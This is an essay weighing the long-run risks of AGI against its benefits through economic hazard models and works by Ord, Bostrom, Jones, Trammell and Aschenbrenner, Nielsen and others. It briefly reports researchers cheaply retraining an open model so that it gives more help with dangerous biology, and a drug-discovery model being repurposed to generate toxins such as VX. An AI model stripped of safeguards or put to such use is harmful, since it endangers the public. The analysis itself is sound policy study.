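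AGI that adds 0.19 percentage points of hazard halves the total if the world is already fairly safe, but still more than triples the total if the hazard is already 0.1 percent. In this model, people who think the present world is very dangerous therefore have less to lose by building AGI.

A permanent danger also does much more harm than a one-time danger. If AGI carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in its first year and none afterwards, the total would still be about nine times as large as without it. A permanent rise of 0.19 points is much smaller in any one year, but people have to survive it every year.

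Nobody knows the true hazard, and the model counts a good year in the distant future as equal to a good year now.

The hazard might also keep rising. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI economy whose side effects slowly make the Earth more dangerous for people. In one version, the annual hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount. If that amount were 0.1 percentage points and consumption grew by 10 percent a year, the hazard would rise from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent in 240 years, and civilisation would have roughly a 30 percent chance of lasting that long. An AI system whose values became fixed before anyone discovered the link between consumption and the hazard might do nothing about it.

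### Bringing the end forward

Economists usually treat faster progress as a benefit because people reach the better years sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord (2024) argues that whether it is a benefit depends on what eventually ends humanity. He imagines that every kind of progress, from medicine to morals, moves a year ahead of where it would have been and stays ahead. He assumes that the quality of life generally rises, that humanity's future is finite, and that a good year is worth the same whenever it comes. His measure, described in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, is the area under a curve of value over time.

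Suppose humanity has nine years left, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, for a total of 45. Now suppose progress jumps ahead by a year. If humanity's end has a fixed date, for example because the Sun burns out, people get years worth 2 to 10, and the total rises to 54. But if the end comes when people invent a particular weapon, it also comes a year sooner. People then get only the years worth 2 to 9, a total of 44, because they lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing in its place.

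The possible gain here is 9 and the possible loss is 1, so moving ahead is worthwhile on average if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the end has a fixed date. Ord gives the same threshold for a future whose final years are ten times as good as the present, and considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress. He argues that all the evidence of how much progress has improved people's lives can't settle whether it also brings the end closer, but he doesn't claim that progress is bad.

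AGI would probably do more than move progress ahead by a year. If all progress became ten times as fast and humanity ended when it reached a certain level of technology, people would pass through the same stages but spend a tenth of the time in each. The total in the example would fall from 45 to 4.5. Amodei hopes for about this much acceleration in biology, so the question of what ends humanity matters far more for AGI than for an ordinary invention.

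AGI also wouldn't speed everything up equally. It might help virologists much more than diplomats. Ord points out that if faster progress in general is harmful but faster progress in some areas is good, then faster progress in the remaining areas must be more harmful than faster progress in general. He thinks this could be a reason to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to delay technology.

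One reply is that technology could lengthen humanity's future by protecting it from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord doubts this would help much, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries of such dangers. He puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, so AGI could remove little risk. Another reply is that people care more about the near future. That could justify haste, but only by accepting a smaller total benefit to have it earlier.

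### The record of general intelligence

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, finds very little evolutionary evidence that general intelligence helps a species survive, a benefit most people take for granted. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years with little change in their shape, and microbes called cyanobacteria have lasted at least 2.7 billion.

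Intelligence doesn't seem to have helped animals survive mass extinctions either. When an asteroid killed about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and could shelter underground or in water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. Klotz also cites a study that found that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Larger brains help individual birds survive, so a trait can benefit each animal and still endanger the species.

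Klotz argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only 10,000 more to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks even a well-aligned AGI would have this problem, because the ability to change the world would exceed the ability to predict the results.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair in one respect, because they are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so humans haven't existed for an unusually short time, and their ancestors go back as far as any crab's. The old lineages are also the ones that happened to survive, as Klotz acknowledges. Many others with simple nervous systems died out.

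Mass extinctions are weak evidence because no species with general intelligence had to face one. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Klotz calls this kind of reply speculative, since nobody has yet prevented an extinction, but it is no more speculative than using the fate of the dinosaurs to predict what would happen to a species that can change an asteroid's orbit.

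Animals can also ruin their surroundings without being intelligent. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. They multiplied to about 6,000 and ate most of the lichen, and after one hard winter only 42 remained. Intelligence makes a very important difference in scale, because it makes similar damage to the whole planet possible.

Even perfect evidence about survival would help us estimate only *h*, the yearly hazard, and not *v*, the value of each year, which matters as well. If only survival mattered, curing children of malaria would achieve almost nothing, because the species would survive anyway. Klotz distinguishes survival from other kinds of value and partly accepts this objection, but he replies that the practical case for AGI is itself about survival. That reply is mostly wrong, because a painless hip or a warm house improves a life without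 making humanity last any longer.

His strongest point is that over the last century people have found ways to destroy themselves faster than they have found ways to prevent it. One century is a short record, and the catastrophe hasn't happened, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

### Discovery and defence

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been useful or mixed, but one still in the urn might be an invention that destroys any civilisation that makes it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, calls such an invention a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that almost anyone could make and that could end humanity.

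Nobody knows whether one exists. Clever people can overlook what is physically possible. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of an American bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing.

Nielsen doubts that aligning AI systems would remove this danger. Knowledge of how something works can be used to help or to harm. Quantum mechanics made both modern electronics and nuclear weapons possible. Knowing how a virus gets past the immune system could help one person deliver a gene therapy and another start an epidemic.

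A well-aligned system could refuse to help someone cause harm, but armies, idealists and careless companies might build systems that don't refuse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites researchers who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available AI model so that it would help far more with dangerous biology. He concludes that people could keep control of every AI system and still destroy themselves with what the systems discovered.

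An attacker needs more than knowledge. Nuclear weapons haven't spread to small groups, partly because governments control uranium and plutonium fairly well. Slow steps such as laboratory work would delay a weapon as well as a cure, but they would delay the weapon less, because a company has to prove that its drug is safe and an attacker doesn't.

Defence often depends on laws, inspections and cooperation between countries, which Nielsen expects to move more slowly than research. If people discover a serious new danger every 20 years and take 10 years to build a defence against it, they are exposed half the time. If AGI makes discovery ten times as fast and defences still take 10 years, a new danger appears every two years. People then face about five dangers at once, and these may make one another worse.

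The result is much better if AGI also speeds up defence. If each defence takes one year, people are again exposed half the time, but to each danger for only a tenth as long. AGI would then have made people safer over the whole list of dangers.

Fire is an encouraging example. Nielsen points out that people protect themselves with safer building materials, alarms and fire brigades, rather than by trying to make matches that can't light the wrong thing. By one estimate, the United States was spending more than 300 billion dollars a year on fire safety in 2014. Nielsen suggests that similar protection against disease might be affordable, since floor space in a high-security biology laboratory costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco.

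Sceptics of the vulnerable world hypothesis also point to the ozone layer, which governments agreed to protect once scientists had found the damage. Nielsen accepts that people have handled thousands of inventions this way, letting them spread and then correcting the problems, but he thinks this approach could fail when a new technology arrives suddenly. People can sometimes act before any damage occurs, however. Scientists who were working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary molecules, publicly gave up the work after concluding that immune systems might not recognise the bacteria. Few people could have made such bacteria at the time, so the decision was easier to enforce than it would be if any student could ask an AGI for help.

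### Leaving a dangerous world sooner

Refusing to build AGI would also leave people with the dangers they already face. AGI might help detect new diseases early, produce vaccines faster or check whether countries were keeping an arms agreement. If AGI halved a hazard of 0.1 percent a year while making each year ten times as good, the total value of the future would rise twentyfold.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a broader case that faster technological progress often reduces the risk that humanity ever destroys itself. In their model,

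chance of surviving indefinitely = exp(−sum of the hazard over all future years)

where exp is the exponential function. As with the risk of losing control of an AI, the chance is above zero only if the sum stays finite.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is 61 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 78 percent. If progress stops in the middle of the stage, the hazard continues, and the chance of surviving another thousand years is less than 1 percent. Aschenbrenner puts this more boldly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

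If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe comes eventually, however fast or slowly technology advances. Slower progress may still postpone it for a very long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, and by Ord's measure those extra years could be worth a great deal.

They also give a reason why the hazard might fall. As people get richer, another coat or holiday adds less to their lives, and they become more willing to pay for safety. In the simulation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner run,

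hazard = constant × technology × (share of possible consumption)²

If technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, they consume as much as before, which is now half of what they could consume. Doubling technology multiplies the hazard by 2, and halving the share consumed multiplies it by ¼, so the hazard falls to half its old level. At first people prefer to consume the gains, so the hazard rises. Later they spend more on safety and it falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In this model, survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption shrinks fast enough as people get richer, which fits the usual estimates in economics.

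The simulation starts from a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which begins to fall after about 25 years, and gives humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-off risk of slightly more than 1 percent from the leap would cancel the benefit. If survival were the only aim, even a leap past the whole dangerous period would not be worth a one-off risk above 35 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers for clarity, so these results aren't forecasts, but they show how easily the dangers of AGI itself could outweigh the safety it brings.

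Those dangers may come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, the total risk is the same whether people run the experiments quickly or slowly, and they can reduce it only by skipping some. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, going faster increases the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no general answer for risks of this kind, although a good policy response can make faster growth safer.

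They also show the danger of safety improving at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. In one of their examples, protective tools improve at a fixed pace while technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls from a positive number to zero. This is close to Nielsen's worry about slow institutions, and AGI could easily produce the same imbalance.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, uses this to argue for speeding up, since waiting doesn't remove risk, which is instead "outrun". But a passage it quotes from the paper allows for a finite safest rate, above which faster growth adds more danger than it removes. An economy growing by 2 percent a year might be below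 that rate and one growing by 30 percent far above it, so an argument against zero growth doesn't settle whether to build AGI.

### How long the danger would last

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people can destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to prevent it. If he was right, AGI might increase the danger for a while and still be worth having.

Suppose again that AGI makes each year ten times as good and raises the hazard from 0.01 to 0.2 percent, but that the hazard later falls back to 0.01 percent. If it falls back after 100 years, the total value is about 8 times what it would have been without AGI. If it falls back after 1,000 years, the total is 1.8 times the value without AGI, and after 2,000 years it is only two thirds of that value. The hazard also has to fall a long way for AGI to increase the total. If it fell to 0.1 percent after the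 first 100 years and stayed there, the total would be about 9 percent lower than without AGI.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people have good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Harris's *Summary* (2023) presents his paper *High Risk, Low Reward* as a challenge to the view that reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value. That view depends on humanity having a very long future. But if the risk is high now and stays high, humanity probably doesn't have long left even if it survives one danger, because it would still face others.

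Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that others have mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, and they offer the Kuznets curve as one. Thorstad had criticised an earlier draft for treating risk as a result of consumption, because the dangers people fear most, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from technology. The newer model answers that criticism by making risk depend directly on technology. It still assumes that people respond to the risk about as well as they could, given how much they care about the future.

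Governments so far seem to do too little to reduce existential risk. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many measures against smaller disasters. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do much less than concern for people alive today would alone justify.

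AGI itself might keep the danger low. If an AI system's goals could last as long as some researchers expect, a well-designed system might guard against new weapons for millions of years. It would first have to be safe, and people would have to accept a guardian they might never be able to replace.

Growing wealth is a less drastic route to safety, but it works only if the people in danger can decide how to spend it. If AGI's gains went mainly to machines or to a few owners, most people could live in a much richer world and still be unable to pay to protect it. The owners would want to survive too, but they might find it cheaper to build shelters for themselves than to protect everyone.

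## Whether shorter-lived gains justify the risk, and whether narrow AI could supply them

Probably the best reply to critics' arguments about the long run is that AGI's benefits to individuals would still matter even if it brought humanity's end closer. If AGI cured a six-year-old girl of leukaemia, she could grow up, work and have children, and a disaster in 2150 could not undo that. Medicine is likewise useful even though the patients it treats eventually die of something else.

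The reply shows that a gain can be real without lasting for ever, but "illusory" can still be a fair description in some cases. Suppose a village drills a well that runs dry after thirty years. If the villagers then go back to carrying water from the river, as they would have done without the well, they have had thirty years of clean water and lost nothing. But if the drilling also dried up the river, their grandchildren have no water. The first villagers still gained, but it would be wrong to say that the well made the village better off over the generations.

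If an AGI cures a girl's disease but later kills her grandchildren, whether the cure was worth having depends on how large the gains and losses are, and on whose interests count.

### One person's gamble

Take a man who expects to live another 40 years. If AGI goes well he will have 1,000 years instead, and if it goes badly he will die at once. With a chance *x* of dying, he can expect

(1 − *x*) × 1,000 years

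This is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 96 percent, so he should accept any risk below that if he wants to maximize his expected years of life. The limit depends on how long he would live without AGI and how many years AGI would add.

| Years left without AGI | Highest risk worth taking for 1,000 years in all | Highest risk worth taking for 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 93% | 22% |
| 40 | 96% | 33% |
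| 5 | 99.5% | 80% |

Hardly anyone would accept a 95 percent chance of dying tomorrow, however many years they would gain by surviving. One reason may be that the 900th year of a life seems less valuable than the 50th. Health economists have estimated how quickly extra years lose value, and with a typical estimate, the highest risk of death the man would accept falls from 96 to 91 percent. That is still far more risk than most people would take, so they must also care about something else. They may have children to bring up, or doubt that anyone can deliver the 1,000 years.

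### Surgery for everyone

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to everyone now alive. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player would be safe if he put the gun down. People are not safe without superintelligence, since about 170,000 die every day. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will die without it.

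Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. This gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. That figure is only the break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk.

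Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. By Bostrom's equations, people can expect the most years if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

At that point, waiting a little longer would add too little safety to make up for the people who would die in the meantime. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent.

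| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best waits are mostly short, because fast research soon removes most of the danger and waiting achieves little when research is very slow. The results change if people care less about distant years. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good, it falls back to zero.

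Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the actual system. He therefore favours reaching AGI quickly and pausing just before its full release. In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months.

The death rate of 2.5 percent overstates the harm of waiting. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, but the current 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the people alive. Bostrom's rate is an average over the rest of people's lives, and most of those deaths are decades away. At the present death rate, and if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, developers should wait until the risk is about 6 percent, not 19. Starting from 20 percent, that takes around ten years instead of eight months.

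When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that he had left out factors that matter for deciding what would be best overall. The largest omission is the interests of people who haven't been born yet. Bostrom also thinks that no particular policy follows from his analysis.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom included those people in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. He argues that safety still matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay might last for decades. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten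 million years, and reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a delay of ten years.

The two papers are consistent, because Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first. Philosophers call caring only about existing people a person-affecting view. Its supporters argue that people who never exist aren't harmed by not existing, so no one owes it to them to create them.

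That position is respectable, but it doesn't settle the matter even for people who hold it. Many of them want grandchildren, and want their language, their city and their work to outlast them, so a calculation that counts only their own remaining years leaves out some of what they care about most.

### Money and years of life

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much to a person's life as the one before. If γ is 2, there is a ceiling. Jones starts from the fact that Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. With present consumption as 1 and γ at 2,

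value of a year = 7 − 1/consumption

A year is worth 6 today. Doubling consumption would raise this to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway, so even infinite wealth justifies a risk of no more than about 7 percent.

The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. Growth without AI is 2 percent a year.

| γ | For growth of 10% a year | For infinite consumption at once | For growth of 10% and half the death rate |
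|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate makes such a difference because it doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 to 200 years, and the benefit of extra years isn't capped the way the benefit of extra consumption is. For people who would get little from a fourth holiday or a bigger house, the case for taking a serious risk depends almost entirely on medical advances.

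Small changes in the extinction risk matter too. In a simpler version of the model, AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. If γ is 1, people should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they shouldn't start in either case. Jones made up both risks for illustration.

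He also finds that concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. In a world where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that doubling. But this assumes that people must take the longer lives now or never have them. If they could have them safely fifty years later, they would be risking the whole future to get them fifty years sooner. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to include pauses, and after correcting a programming error in 2025 found cases in which pausing is best.

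### Consent

A heart patient can decide whether to risk her own operation, but a few companies building AGI would impose its risk on eight billion people, hardly any of whom have agreed to it. No single level of risk would suit them all. If AGI added 20 years to each life but had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, a woman with five years left would gain expected years, while a child with seventy left would lose them. Many people also don't judge such gambles by expected years. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he responded to Bostrom's paper, treats the paper in *full speed ahead* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

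Nobody asked people who are already dying whether they were willing to wait, either, and that should count for something. Still, most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to cure her, and doctors may not try a dangerous drug on patients who refuse it, even if the results would save others. Governments impose some risks on everyone, for example by licensing power stations, but those risks are small and voters can remove the government. The lack of consent is a strong objection to a company deciding alone. It would be weaker if elected governments decided together, although children and future generations would still have no vote.

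The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may also accept too much risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) argues that a risk of a few percent can be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish developers who want to live to enjoy the results have reason to accept more. Safety research that makes the technology only somewhat safer might persuade such developers to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

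### The price of a year or two

A person can expect huge benefits from AI and still want to slow its development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, so he knows the harm a delay can do. He still argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work has time to catch up. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

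A rough calculation supports him. If AGI could prevent every death from the day of its launch, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, or 0.76 percent of the people alive. The true number would be lower, because treatments take time to test and distribute. So even if only existing people count, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.76 percentage points. A two-year delay that reduced the risk from 10 to 8 percent would save about 164 million lives on average and lead to at most 124 million deaths.

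The calculation assumes that people would use the time well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret military projects or to countries that take less care. Chips could keep improving, so that AI advanced in one dangerous leap when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, in which case nobody would get the cures. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they are much stronger against a ban with no end date than against a two-year delay.

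In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. His company, Anthropic, has so far offered very little of the delay he asks for. For 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate and thinks development has to stop. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models will follow once AI starts to improve itself, the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

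### What narrow AI can already do

If medicine is the main reason to take the risk, the case for taking it depends largely on whether people could get the medicine without AGI. Landry, who expects lasting benefits only from narrow AI, gave two examples of it on The Jim Rutt Show: a system that answers medical questions and a robot that works on one particular factory floor. The makers of such systems can say fairly exactly what each should do and test whether it does.

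Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion in *Keep the Future Human*, but he classifies AI differently, by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks systems that combine high levels of all three are the most dangerous, and he would forbid those while allowing powerful systems that lack at least one. A brilliant chemistry program would be legal, as would a broadly knowledgeable assistant that acted only when asked. This gives up less than Landry's approach, since people could keep using fairly general tools.

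Narrow AI has a good record in science and medicine, where it has been useful without general abilities. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Biologists used to work out protein shapes one at a time, often over years. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used an AI system to help read breast scans found 29 percent more cancers than those who didn't, and had 44 percent less reading to do.

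### Problems that may need generality

In each of these successes, the researchers knew what question they wanted to answer and had many examples with the right answers. AlphaFold's makers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had collected over half a century. There is no comparable collection of successful treatments for Alzheimer's disease, and it isn't even clear what a program should predict. Someone has to do the more general work of reading widely, noticing that two results don't fit together, guessing why and designing an experiment to find out.

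Landry himself says that planning for a business or a war takes a general system, because so many things happen at once and affect one another. The same could be true of ageing, which involves nearly every organ.

But people are generally intelligent too. A laboratory with good scientists and excellent narrow tools already has the general intelligence it needs, though in limited supply. AGI would add the equivalent of millions of tireless scientists. For most diseases, the choice is therefore probably between an earlier cure and a later one, and how much later is very uncertain. If scientists with narrow tools would cure Alzheimer's in 2065 and AGI would cure it in 2040, AGI would help the people who would otherwise have suffered from the disease in those 25 years. That would prevent an enormous amount of suffering, but it is a finite benefit to weigh against the risk.

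### Keeping narrow AI narrow

Another difficulty is that narrow tools may gradually become more general. A hospital might buy a program that reads scans, and its doctors might then want it to read patients' notes, suggest tests, order them and book the appointments, since each addition saves somebody time. A seller also earns more from one system that can serve doctors, lawyers and teachers than from three separate ones.

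Landry expects this to happen. He told Rutt that as long as enough people believe general AI will solve everything, market forces will push developers towards it, much as excitement about democracy and free libraries helped to promote the early internet. His argument implies that people who choose narrow AI would also need rules to keep it narrow. Such rules are easier to write for extreme cases than for the hospital's program, which crosses no obvious line as it goes from reading scans to running the ward.

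Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company took a program they used to avoid poisonous molecules and set it to look for them instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. So a world that stopped at narrow AI would avoid some of the risks of AGI, such as losing control to it, but would still have to guard against misuse.

### Which benefits need AGI

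The promises differ a great deal in how much they depend on generality.

| Promised benefit | Does it plausibly need AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better diagnosis, protein structures, new materials | No | Narrow systems already do much of this |
| Teaching every child to read | Probably not | A tutor has to be good at one subject and at talking to children |
| Cures for Alzheimer's disease and ageing | Unclear | Scientists with narrow tools may succeed, but perhaps decades later |
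| A tenfold rise in world income within two decades | Yes | Machines would have to do most kinds of work |
| An end to the need for paid work | Yes | This requires machines that can do nearly every job |

Research is the main obstacle to very fast growth. Jones estimates that growth of 10 percent a year would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. The human population can't grow that quickly, so machines would have to do the research. But by his figures, extra income justifies less risk than the other benefits do if additional consumption quickly loses value as people get richer.

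The uncertain row matters most, because longer life is the benefit that makes large risks seem acceptable in both Jones's model and Bostrom's. Bostrom agrees that specialised AI might produce treatments for ageing before anyone launches AGI, but he doubts they would reduce deaths quickly, because clinical trials take so long. If people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, because most people alive today could then expect to live long enough to benefit from a much safer system.
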